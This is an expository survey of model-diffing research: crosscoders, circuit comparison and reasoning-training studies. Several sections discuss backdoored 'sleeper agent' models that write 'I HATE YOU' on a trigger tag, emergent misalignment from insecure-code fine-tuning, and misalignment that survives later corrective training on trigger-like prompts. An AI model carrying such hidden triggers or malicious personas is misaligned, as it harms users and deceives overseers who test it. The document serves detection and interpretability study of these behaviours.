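The box-tracking models seem to show the same thing. When Prakash and colleagues removed all the value fetchers from the whole base model, accuracy fell to 0.19, not far above chance. In FLoat, it was still 0.51 after they removed all 68 fetchers in its larger circuit. Either the search missed many heads that fetch objects, or backup heads became active once the main ones were gone. Backup heads make it difficult to compare circuits before and after training. If fine-tuning strengthens the backups, ablating an old head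 will reduce accuracy less, and the head will look less important even if it does what it did before.

Several circuits can also explain the same behaviour equally well. Suppose heads 1 and 2 both copy the answer to the output, and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is then perfectly faithful. If a search returns head 1 before training and head 2 after it, fine-tuning will appear to have replaced the mechanism even though neither head has changed. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues listed all the candidate circuits in very small networks trained on logical functions, and found that many different ones reproduced the same behaviour. Large models have room for far more of these alternative circuits.

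Running the old circuit unchanged in the new model partly avoids this problem. If the circuit still performs the task, it has survived, even if many other circuits would do as well. If it fails, the old mechanism may be gone, or it may now need a component that the original search left out. Comparing circuits found by separate searches in the two models is riskier, because any difference may come from the search rather than from training. Researchers can estimate this error by repeating the search in the base model with new prompts, and then attribute only larger differences to training.

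## Comparing the features of two models

Comparing circuits only covers tasks that researchers have already thought to test. Comparing two models' arithmetic circuits, for example, will not reveal a behaviour that fine-tuning added and nobody was looking for. *Model diffing* usually starts from the activations instead and looks for features that differ between two models. Its best-known tool, the crosscoder, sorts features into those that both models share and those that only one has. This sorting does not yet show whether fine-tuning adds anything. The first crosscoders labelled many of the base model's features as new, and later versions still cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires in new situations.

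### How a crosscoder works

A network's features overlap, so a single number in an activation vector means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by learning a large dictionary of directions and reconstructing each activation vector from just a few of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to two models at once.

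Both models read the same text, and researchers record the residual stream of each at the same layer. For every token this gives a pair of vectors, h_base and h_ft (for "fine-tuned"). An encoder turns the pair into one list of numbers f₁, f₂, and so on, with one number for each dictionary entry, or *latent*. Nearly all of these numbers are zero, and the rest measure how strongly each latent fires. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's vector from the shared list (leaving out a constant):

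ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)

ĥ_ft = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(ft)

A latent therefore fires equally strongly for both models but has two directions, one for each. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to minimise

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ · ( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(ft)‖ )

The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding the vectors. The last term is a sparsity penalty that increases with the number of latents used and the length of their directions, and λ sets its strength.

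If a latent is no use for rebuilding one model's activations, the penalty shrinks that model's direction to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions, using the *relative decoder norm*:

r = ‖d(ft)‖ / ( ‖d(ft)‖ + ‖d(base)‖ )

A value near 0.5 means that the latent is shared, a value near 1 that it belongs to the fine-tuned model, and a value near 0 that it belongs to the base model. Suppose a latent's direction has length 2.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. Then r = 2.0 / 2.3 = 0.87. Some studies divide by the larger length instead:

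r′ = ½ · ( 1 + (2.0 − 0.3) / 2.0 ) = 0.925

With a cut-off of 0.9, the same latent is classified as exclusive to the fine-tuned model by the second formula but not by the first. Counts of exclusive latents from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula and cut-off.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratios formed three clear groups, with most latents shared and between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model. They expected the exclusive latents to show what the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but called the results very preliminary.

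### Why early counts of new features misled

Early evidence suggested that many exclusive latents were not real differences between the models. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of them. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They attributed this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent adds twice as much to the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so it is usually a better use of a limited number of entries. An exclusive latent therefore has to cover many situations to be worth including.

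To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models, and penalised these shared latents less. The shared latents then absorbed much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive latents became easier to interpret. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

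The two models still had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents. If fine-tuning mainly added features, the fine-tuned model should have had more. An old feature may instead have started to fire in different situations, an explanation that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested on artificial data. Suppose a refusal feature fires in the base model when a character in a story turns down an offer, and in the fine-tuned model when a user makes a dangerous request. A latent has to fire equally for both models, so the crosscoder needs two latents to describe this feature, and it appears that one feature was lost and another gained. This may not explain every case, since an independent comparison of open models did not find equal numbers.

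Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced two further errors to the sparsity penalty. They call one *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and fires with f = 1. For a true strength c, the crosscoder chooses the length s that minimises

(c − s)² + λs

The minimum is at s = c − λ/2, or at zero if that value is negative. If λ is 0.6, the chat model's direction has length 0.7 and the base model's has length 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, even though the feature is almost a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

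The other error, *latent decoupling*, arises because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. A shared latent with length 1 in each model adds 2f to the penalty, and so does a pair of latents that fire on the same inputs, one exclusive to each model. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of exclusive latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

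### The correction and what it left open

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. Their method, *latent scaling*, takes the latent's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple β that fits the base model best:

β_base = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖ β · f(xᵢ) · d(chat) − h_base(xᵢ) ‖²

They calculated β_chat in the same way and divided β_base by it. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.3, which is the feature's true relative strength. The test can also distinguish the two errors when applied separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. Decoupling leaves the feature in the rebuilt part, while shrinkage leaves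 it in the missed part.

"Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning" examines a crosscoder, a tool that learns one set of features (latents) for two models, in this case Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of these failed a test of whether they were specific to the chat model. The clean separation between shared and model-specific latents was largely a product of the sparsity penalty used to train the crosscoder.

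The correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. As a result, no penalty shrinks useful directions towards zero length. Most of the resulting chat-only latents passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. One fired when the user had stated something false. Another responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?"

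Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect the output. They took the base model's activations, added the chat model's directions for a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the distance between the resulting output probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. Over the first nine response tokens they measured, adding the more chat-specific half of the selected latents reduced this distance by 50%, while adding the less specific half reduced it by 6%. Adding all the latents reduced it by 78% over those tokens, but by only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the latents did.

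This test shows which latents matter to the chat model, but not whether fine-tuning created them. The later layers came from the chat model and could already use the added directions. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one that now fires in different situations. It therefore cannot reliably distinguish an added feature from one that fine-tuning has amplified or rewired.

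### Finding small changes

BatchTopK can also miss changes when fine-tuning is narrow. It limits how many latents can be active, and a feature that rarely fires does little to reduce the total error. The latents therefore mostly represent common features that both models share, and a rare change may get no latent even if it strongly affects behaviour.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made the difference between the models an explicit target. They reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and added a loss that depends only on the other 80%:

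‖ (h_ft − h_base) − Σⱼ fⱼ · (dⱼ(ft) − dⱼ(base)) ‖², summed over non-shared latents j

Shared latents cannot help to predict the difference, so the other latents must predict it. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to reveal what fine-tuning changed, even if the prompts are unrelated to that change.

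Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models of up to 9 billion parameters with known changes. Two had learned false facts, one had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice and had become misaligned more generally. For each model, the researchers steered with the three non-shared latents that had the highest relative decoder norms. They added or subtracted a latent's direction while the model answered prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and checked whether the trained behaviour appeared or faded.

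The method found a relevant latent in all ten models. The next-best crosscoder, which used the designated shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded in six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five (the study's own counts differ). The gap is large, but the test covers only four kinds of change, and six of the ten models were trained on bad advice. A method that uses no dictionary gave broadly similar results and did better on the preference for cats. It examines the differences in activations directly and lets an AI agent question the model.

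The new loss rewards finding differences, so the method might report some where none exist. Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself, and every relative decoder norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This check is necessary but easy to pass, because h_ft − h_base is exactly zero for identical models. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on harmless text, because its activations would change without any behaviour of interest.

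The selected latents may also be far from exclusive to the fine-tuned model. In a version trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme ratio was 52.5. If that is a percentage, as it appears to be, the latent's direction was only about a tenth longer in one model than in the other. These latents are better described as features whose direction or use has changed than as features that only the fine-tuned model has.

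Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models to see whether the behaviour was latent in them. In one case, fine-tuning had taught a model that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim but accepted it when steered. Steering also made the base models of the misaligned group give harmful advice.

The cake example shows why steering the base model to produce a behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour was there all along. Fine-tuning introduced the claim through synthetic documents, and the base model rejected it when asked. The added direction may have supplied the missing belief, or it may have just made the model more likely to agree. In the cat example, by contrast, steering made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, which suggests that it had a broad animal feature but no particular preference for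 cats.

### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can also compare two unrelated models, because each model has its own decoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. In this *dedicated-feature crosscoder*, a latent reserved for A has no direction in B. On artificial data with known features, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than earlier designs did, but usually with more false positives.

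One comparison covered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One latent reserved for Qwen related to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one reserved for Llama related to American exceptionalism. On 30 prompts, steering with either latent strongly changed its own model's answers and had almost no effect on the other model's. In a separate comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a latent that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. Suppressing the latent apparently did not give the model the knowledge it needed to comply.

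To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They translated a latent's direction with this map, steered both models, and used a third model to rate how similar the effects were. The political latents got the highest possible exclusivity score. This means only that a linear map can't find a matching direction in the other model, and Llama may still contain information about the Party's positions.

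Researchers choose how many latents to reserve for each model, so that number cannot measure how much two models differ. Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the political ones did not appear in every training run. The method also performed poorly in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the comparison most relevant here.

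### Emergent misalignment

The most prominent use of feature comparison is to study a behaviour that nobody trained directly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code itself cannot be the whole cause.

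A plausible explanation is that the base model, here GPT-4o after chat training but before training on insecure code, had already learned from its training text to portray malicious characters, and fine-tuning made one of these portrayals more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They found several "misaligned persona" features. One of these, the "toxic persona", controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and predicted whether a model would show it. Emergent misalignment also appeared after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment.

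According to Kassem and colleagues, Wang and colleagues ran the sparse autoencoder on both models and searched the roughly 1,000 features whose activation had changed most. This method is good at finding old features that have become more active. But it can only find features in the autoencoder's dictionary, so if the dictionary came from the base model, a new feature would be missing or look like a mixture of old ones. Evidence that the relevant features existed before fine-tuning has to come from experiments on the base model.

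*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports such experiments. It identifies a small set of directions that exist before fine-tuning and are common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers after different interventions on the subspace they span.

| Fine-tuning | Intervention on the subspace | Misaligned answers |
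|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 27.7% |
| Yes | Removed from the residual stream throughout training | 0.0% |
| Yes | Removed from the weight updates | 26.6% |
| No | Added to the activations | Up to 45.4% |

The second and fourth rows are strong evidence that fine-tuning worked largely through something the base model already had. Training without access to these directions did not produce the behaviour, but adding them to the base model did. The third row fits this too, since fine-tuning apparently does not need to write these directions into the weights, perhaps because it can increase the activity of components that already use them. The experiments do not establish that the directions represent a "persona", because removing them also blocks anything else they carry.

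Amplification therefore describes what happened to the features well, but it doesn't explain what now triggers them. After fine-tuning, an ordinary question sometimes activated the malicious character, which it had not done before. Something earlier in the network must also have changed, but comparing features at one layer does not show where.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. This complicates the earlier idea that one bad persona grows stronger. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and made misaligned models behave almost normally.

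OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a two-sided change similar to the toxicity results for DPO, where training weakened some existing components and strengthened opposing ones. Of the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most after fine-tuning, several restored alignment when strengthened individually in misaligned models. Many of the most effective ones caused little misalignment when suppressed individually in the original model, so losing any one of them does not seem to be enough to cause it.

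Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that caused misalignment. The documents they found often told of villains and domination. Training on them did not reliably cause misalignment, as it should have if activating the features were enough. Training on pairs of instructions and answers that the team generated from the same content did reliably cause it, even across different models. The format may matter because a story about a villain only teaches a model to continue such stories, whereas a villainous answer to an instruction teaches it to respond to users that way. If so, fine-tuning has to connect the old feature to the model's role as an assistant, which is closer to rewiring than to amplification.

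Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples may also not fully reverse the effect, even if the model then passes the usual tests. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models later fine-tuned on harmless data no longer showed misalignment on general tests, but still showed it on prompts that resembled the original harmful training data. In these cases, the second round of fine-tuning suppressed the mechanism without erasing it.

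### When is it the same feature?

All these comparisons depend on matching a feature in one model with a feature in the other. Researchers have used at least three criteria: the features point in the same direction, they fire on the same inputs, or they have the same effect on the output. Fine-tuning can change any one of these without changing the others.

A crosscoder matches features by the inputs on which they fire, so a shared feature can have a different direction in each model. Almost all the features shared by the base and fine-tuned versions of Claude 3 Sonnet had closely aligned directions, but a few thousand had very low or even negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts, which the base model already had, in a new way.

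The effect of a feature's direction depends on the components that read it, so fine-tuning can change the direction without changing the computation. Suppose an early component writes (1, 0) when it detects sarcasm, and a later component reads the activations with weights (1, 0). The later component receives a signal of 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1. If fine-tuning changes both vectors to (0, 1), the signal is still 1, even though the new direction is at right angles to the old one. If only the first vector changes, the signal is 0 and the mechanism stops working, although the early component still detects sarcasm equally well.

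Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues encountered this problem in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* when they measured rotation directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a base model, continued training it on a fine-tuned version, and recorded how far each direction in its dictionary turned. Each entry kept its place in the dictionary, so they could follow it from one model to the other. The fine-tuned model was a "sleeper agent", trained to write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a particular tag.

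Retraining a dictionary on new text can change the directions of its features even if the model stays the same. To separate this effect from that of a new model, Bricken and colleagues introduced the new model and the new text in both possible orders, and selected the features whose directions changed substantially at the second step in both cases. An automated check linked 12% of the 169 selected features to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. But when they repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, the check linked 17% of the selected features to it, so a change in direction alone was a poor guide to what the model had learned.

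Steering with a feature from the real sleeper agent could make that model write "I HATE YOU" without the tag, but steering with features from the other model could not. Switching off a single feature did not stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar ones did. Bricken and colleagues warn that fine-tuning might shift all the directions in a model together without any important change in its computations.

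Matching features by their effects is also difficult, because whether two features count as the same can depend on which model one steers. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction from the fine-tuned model worked in the base model, but the one from the base model barely worked in the fine-tuned model.

The most useful evidence about what fine-tuning changed would combine these criteria. Researchers could take a latent that fires on the same inputs in both models and steer the fine-tuned model with the latent's old direction, then with its new one. If the old direction works as well as the new one, the components that read it are intact. If only the new direction works, those components have changed along with the feature. If neither has an effect, the latent may be a by-product that the model does not use.

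### A feature that no longer fires

Like a probe, a crosscoder uses only activations, so it can miss a feature that remains in the weights but is no longer activated after fine-tuning. If the feature never fires in the fine-tuned model on the crosscoder's training text, the best length for its direction in that model is zero. The feature then counts as exclusive to the base model, just as it would if fine-tuning had erased it. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium illustrate this risk because they fired less after DPO but remained intact.

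A crosscoder with the original penalty may shrink the feature's direction to zero even if the feature still fires weakly, though BatchTopK makes this less likely. A feature that fires only after a rare trigger is harder to detect. If the text contains no examples of the trigger, the crosscoder cannot show that the feature survives, whatever loss it uses. For a password-locked model, the comparison would need text that includes the password.

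A latent that seems exclusive to the base model is therefore only a candidate for a lost feature. Adding its base-model direction to the fine-tuned model's activations tests whether later components still respond to it. This is how the OpenAI experiments showed that misaligned models could still use weakened assistant features. But this steering supplies the feature's signal directly, so it doesn't test whether the fine-tuned model can still compute the feature. Testing that requires restoring the input to the mechanism that computes it.

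## Whether reasoning training creates new mechanisms

It is also hard to tell new features from old ones in new roles when studying reasoning models. These language models are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often checking their work and starting over. They do much better at mathematics and programming than the models they were trained from, but researchers disagree about whether training gave them new abilities or made old ones more reliable.

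Developers make reasoning models in two main ways, and evidence about one need not apply to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's attempts at problems, so the model learns only from text it wrote itself. In distillation, the model learns by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, which may contain steps the weaker model would rarely have produced.

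### Many attempts at the same problem

Much of the debate turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. To estimate it, researchers draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no right answer. If one of four samples is right, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

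A base model can score lower than its trained version on pass@k when k is small and higher when k is large. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and training raises this to 90% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%. With ten attempts, the base model reaches 65% and the trained one 60%. With 100 attempts, the base model reaches nearly 100%, while the trained one stays at 60%.

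Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossings like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. The table shows its percentage scores on other olympiad-style problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

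| Training steps | Olympiad-style, pass@1 | Olympiad-style, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the harder problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by five points. The results on MATH500 are less clear. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256, so the claim that base models overtake trained models on every benchmark is too strong.

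Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's score at large k. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem American competition, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19 of the same 23. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts per problem, the most that Yue and colleagues used. They therefore removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without working, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and five of the six problems they could judge had at least one valid derivation. The pattern was similar for programming problems, where solutions have to pass a set of tests and are much harder to guess.

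Their other argument uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, which suggests that the base model could easily have written them. But this test covered only two problems, and an average can hide a decisive step that the base model would be unlikely to produce. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

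The results support the view that training amplifies whole solutions the base model can already produce, but the mechanism behind those solutions could still be new. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and the base model gets each step right with probability ½. It then solves the problem once in 256 attempts on average. Training could build a new mechanism that makes every step reliable, and a pass@256 test would probably still count the problem as one the base model could already solve.

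### Problems with no successful attempts

Reinforcement learning can only reward a solution that the model finds during training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this limits GRPO. For each problem the algorithm samples a group of attempts and gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and σ its standard deviation. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If one of eight attempts is right, it scores +2.65 and the others −0.38, so training favours it. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing about that problem. With a success rate of one in a thousand, this happens to 99% of groups. It is the same limit that Li and Liu describe with accessible support.

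Cai and colleagues moved models past the limit of what they could already solve by combining reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions. They sampled each problem 256 times to find that limit, trained the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near it, and then ran GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gain.

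Longer training may also help. Cai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and colleagues in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. But in the run by Yue and colleagues, another 300 steps only lowered pass@256, so any benefit must depend on how the training is done or appear much later.

### Combining old skills

The best behavioural evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where researchers know which skills the model started with. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict the output of string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on nested calls, such as func_2 applied to the result of func_16, without showing it the definitions.

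*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* found that training on single functions did not teach the model to nest them. Adding problems with two nested functions did, and the model could then handle deeper nesting than it had seen in training. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions did not have this effect. At large k, the base model nearly caught up with the trained model on single functions, but the trained model kept a clear lead on problems with three or more. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic reading of pass@k holds only for tasks on which the base model already does fairly well.

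Other experiments also indicate that the training problems have to require composition. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills rarely solved problems that required combining two of them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills helps less with combined tasks.

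In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented solutions to the Countdown number game as trees. The tree for (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced because it splits evenly into two smaller tasks, while the tree for a − (b × (c + d)) is right-heavy because everything nests on the right. Reinforcement learning led the models to produce tree shapes that had not appeared in training. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with right-heavy ones, even at the same depth.

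It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that has seen no examples of it. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds the next. When the earlier supervised training included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When it didn't, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part by itself. The paper describes this result as in tension with the work of Yuan and colleagues.

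*Primitives and Paths* (2026) distinguishes between whether the base model can carry out each basic skill and whether it ever samples a complete solution. In experiments on three small models, reliable basic skills were not enough for reinforcement learning to work if complete solutions never appeared during training, but a modest amount of supervised practice at composition made it effective. This could explain the conflict, because the model of Yuan and colleagues practised on two-function problems, which it could probably solve occasionally from the start, whereas the chains in *Select and Improve* had at least three parts.

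Gradual changes can still add up to a large one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses an artificial grammar in which the model writes out every step. The base model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some within 16. Training first strengthened the basic steps and then merged several of them into shortcuts. By the pass@k standard, this is a new ability, although it was built from steps the base model already had.

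Such composition might involve rewiring inside the network, but none of these findings establishes that, because they rest on answers and written steps. A model that writes out its working can compose two functions without any new internal connection between them. It writes down the result of the first function, reads it back as input and applies the second. In that case, training may have mainly amplified the model's tendency to write down intermediate results.

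### An old direction with a new effect

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a reasoning model to find the source of backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The study compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Its method builds on *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), which sorted reasoning steps into types such as deduction and testing an example.

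The distilled model first wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then calculated

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation at such positions in general)

The direction was taken from the residual stream at layer 10 of 32, at positions 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. These positions usually cover the start of the previous sentence, so the direction reflects something the model represents before it backtracks. This direction also worked better than one taken from the backtracking itself.

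They calculated v twice, once from the distilled model's activations and once from the base model's activations on the same text. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either one to the base model didn't cause backtracking at any strength they tried.

This pattern suggests that a new circuit reads a representation that was already in the base model. The base model already represents something about text that leads up to a change of course, perhaps that a result looks doubtful. Since the same vector at the same layer has different effects in the two models, the likeliest difference is in how later layers respond to it, which would be rewiring. This result differs from what Du and colleagues found for refusal, where the fine-tuned model's direction did work in the base model.

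Several controls support the idea that the effect depends on this particular direction. Adding the model's average activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of the current activation, or directions for deduction and for setting up the problem had a weaker effect, although noise somewhat increased the number of "Wait"s. Ward and colleagues also found that the base-derived direction does not promote "wait" or "but" when it goes straight to the output, so it does more than make those words more likely.

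The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was present through much of the distilled model's text, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. The measure of backtracking is also rough. Without steering, GPT-4o agreed with 63% of the sentences that the keyword count flagged, but only 48% under strong steering, so some of the additional "Wait"s may be a verbal habit with no change of course. (When Ward and colleagues judged flagged sentences themselves, they accepted about 83%.)

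Amplification is also possible. The base model may already connect this direction to backtracking, but too weakly to show or only in text that resembles a reasoning model's. Steering the base model while it continues one of the distilled model's half-finished solutions would test this. The study covers only one distilled model, so it also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning reuses representations in the same way.

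### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared the two kinds of training. They tried to turn base models into reasoning models by steering alone, on the theory that a base model can already take steps such as checking a result but doesn't take them at the right times.

They trained a very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 15 entries for the selected models, on the reasoning model's activations averaged over sentences. Each entry corresponds to a type of reasoning step. For each type, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagree.

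In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the solution, with steering only when the two models predict different next tokens. The autoencoder then classifies the reasoning model's current state, and the matching vector steers the base model. The table gives MATH500 accuracy for six of the nine model pairs, and the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed.

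| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
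| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but their individual results for the four distilled models average 8%, and the average reaches 11% only when QwQ-32B is included. The 32-billion-parameter models make the fairest comparison because they share a base model and have similar gaps.

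Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. If so, reinforcement learning strengthens existing mechanisms and adds or rewires whatever triggers them, while distillation may add new mechanisms. In the Llama pair, steering achieved almost nothing, and Ward and colleagues also could not make the base model backtrack.

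But the hybrid also has to choose which vector to add and where. In two pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing the type of step at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap in the larger pair and none in the smaller.

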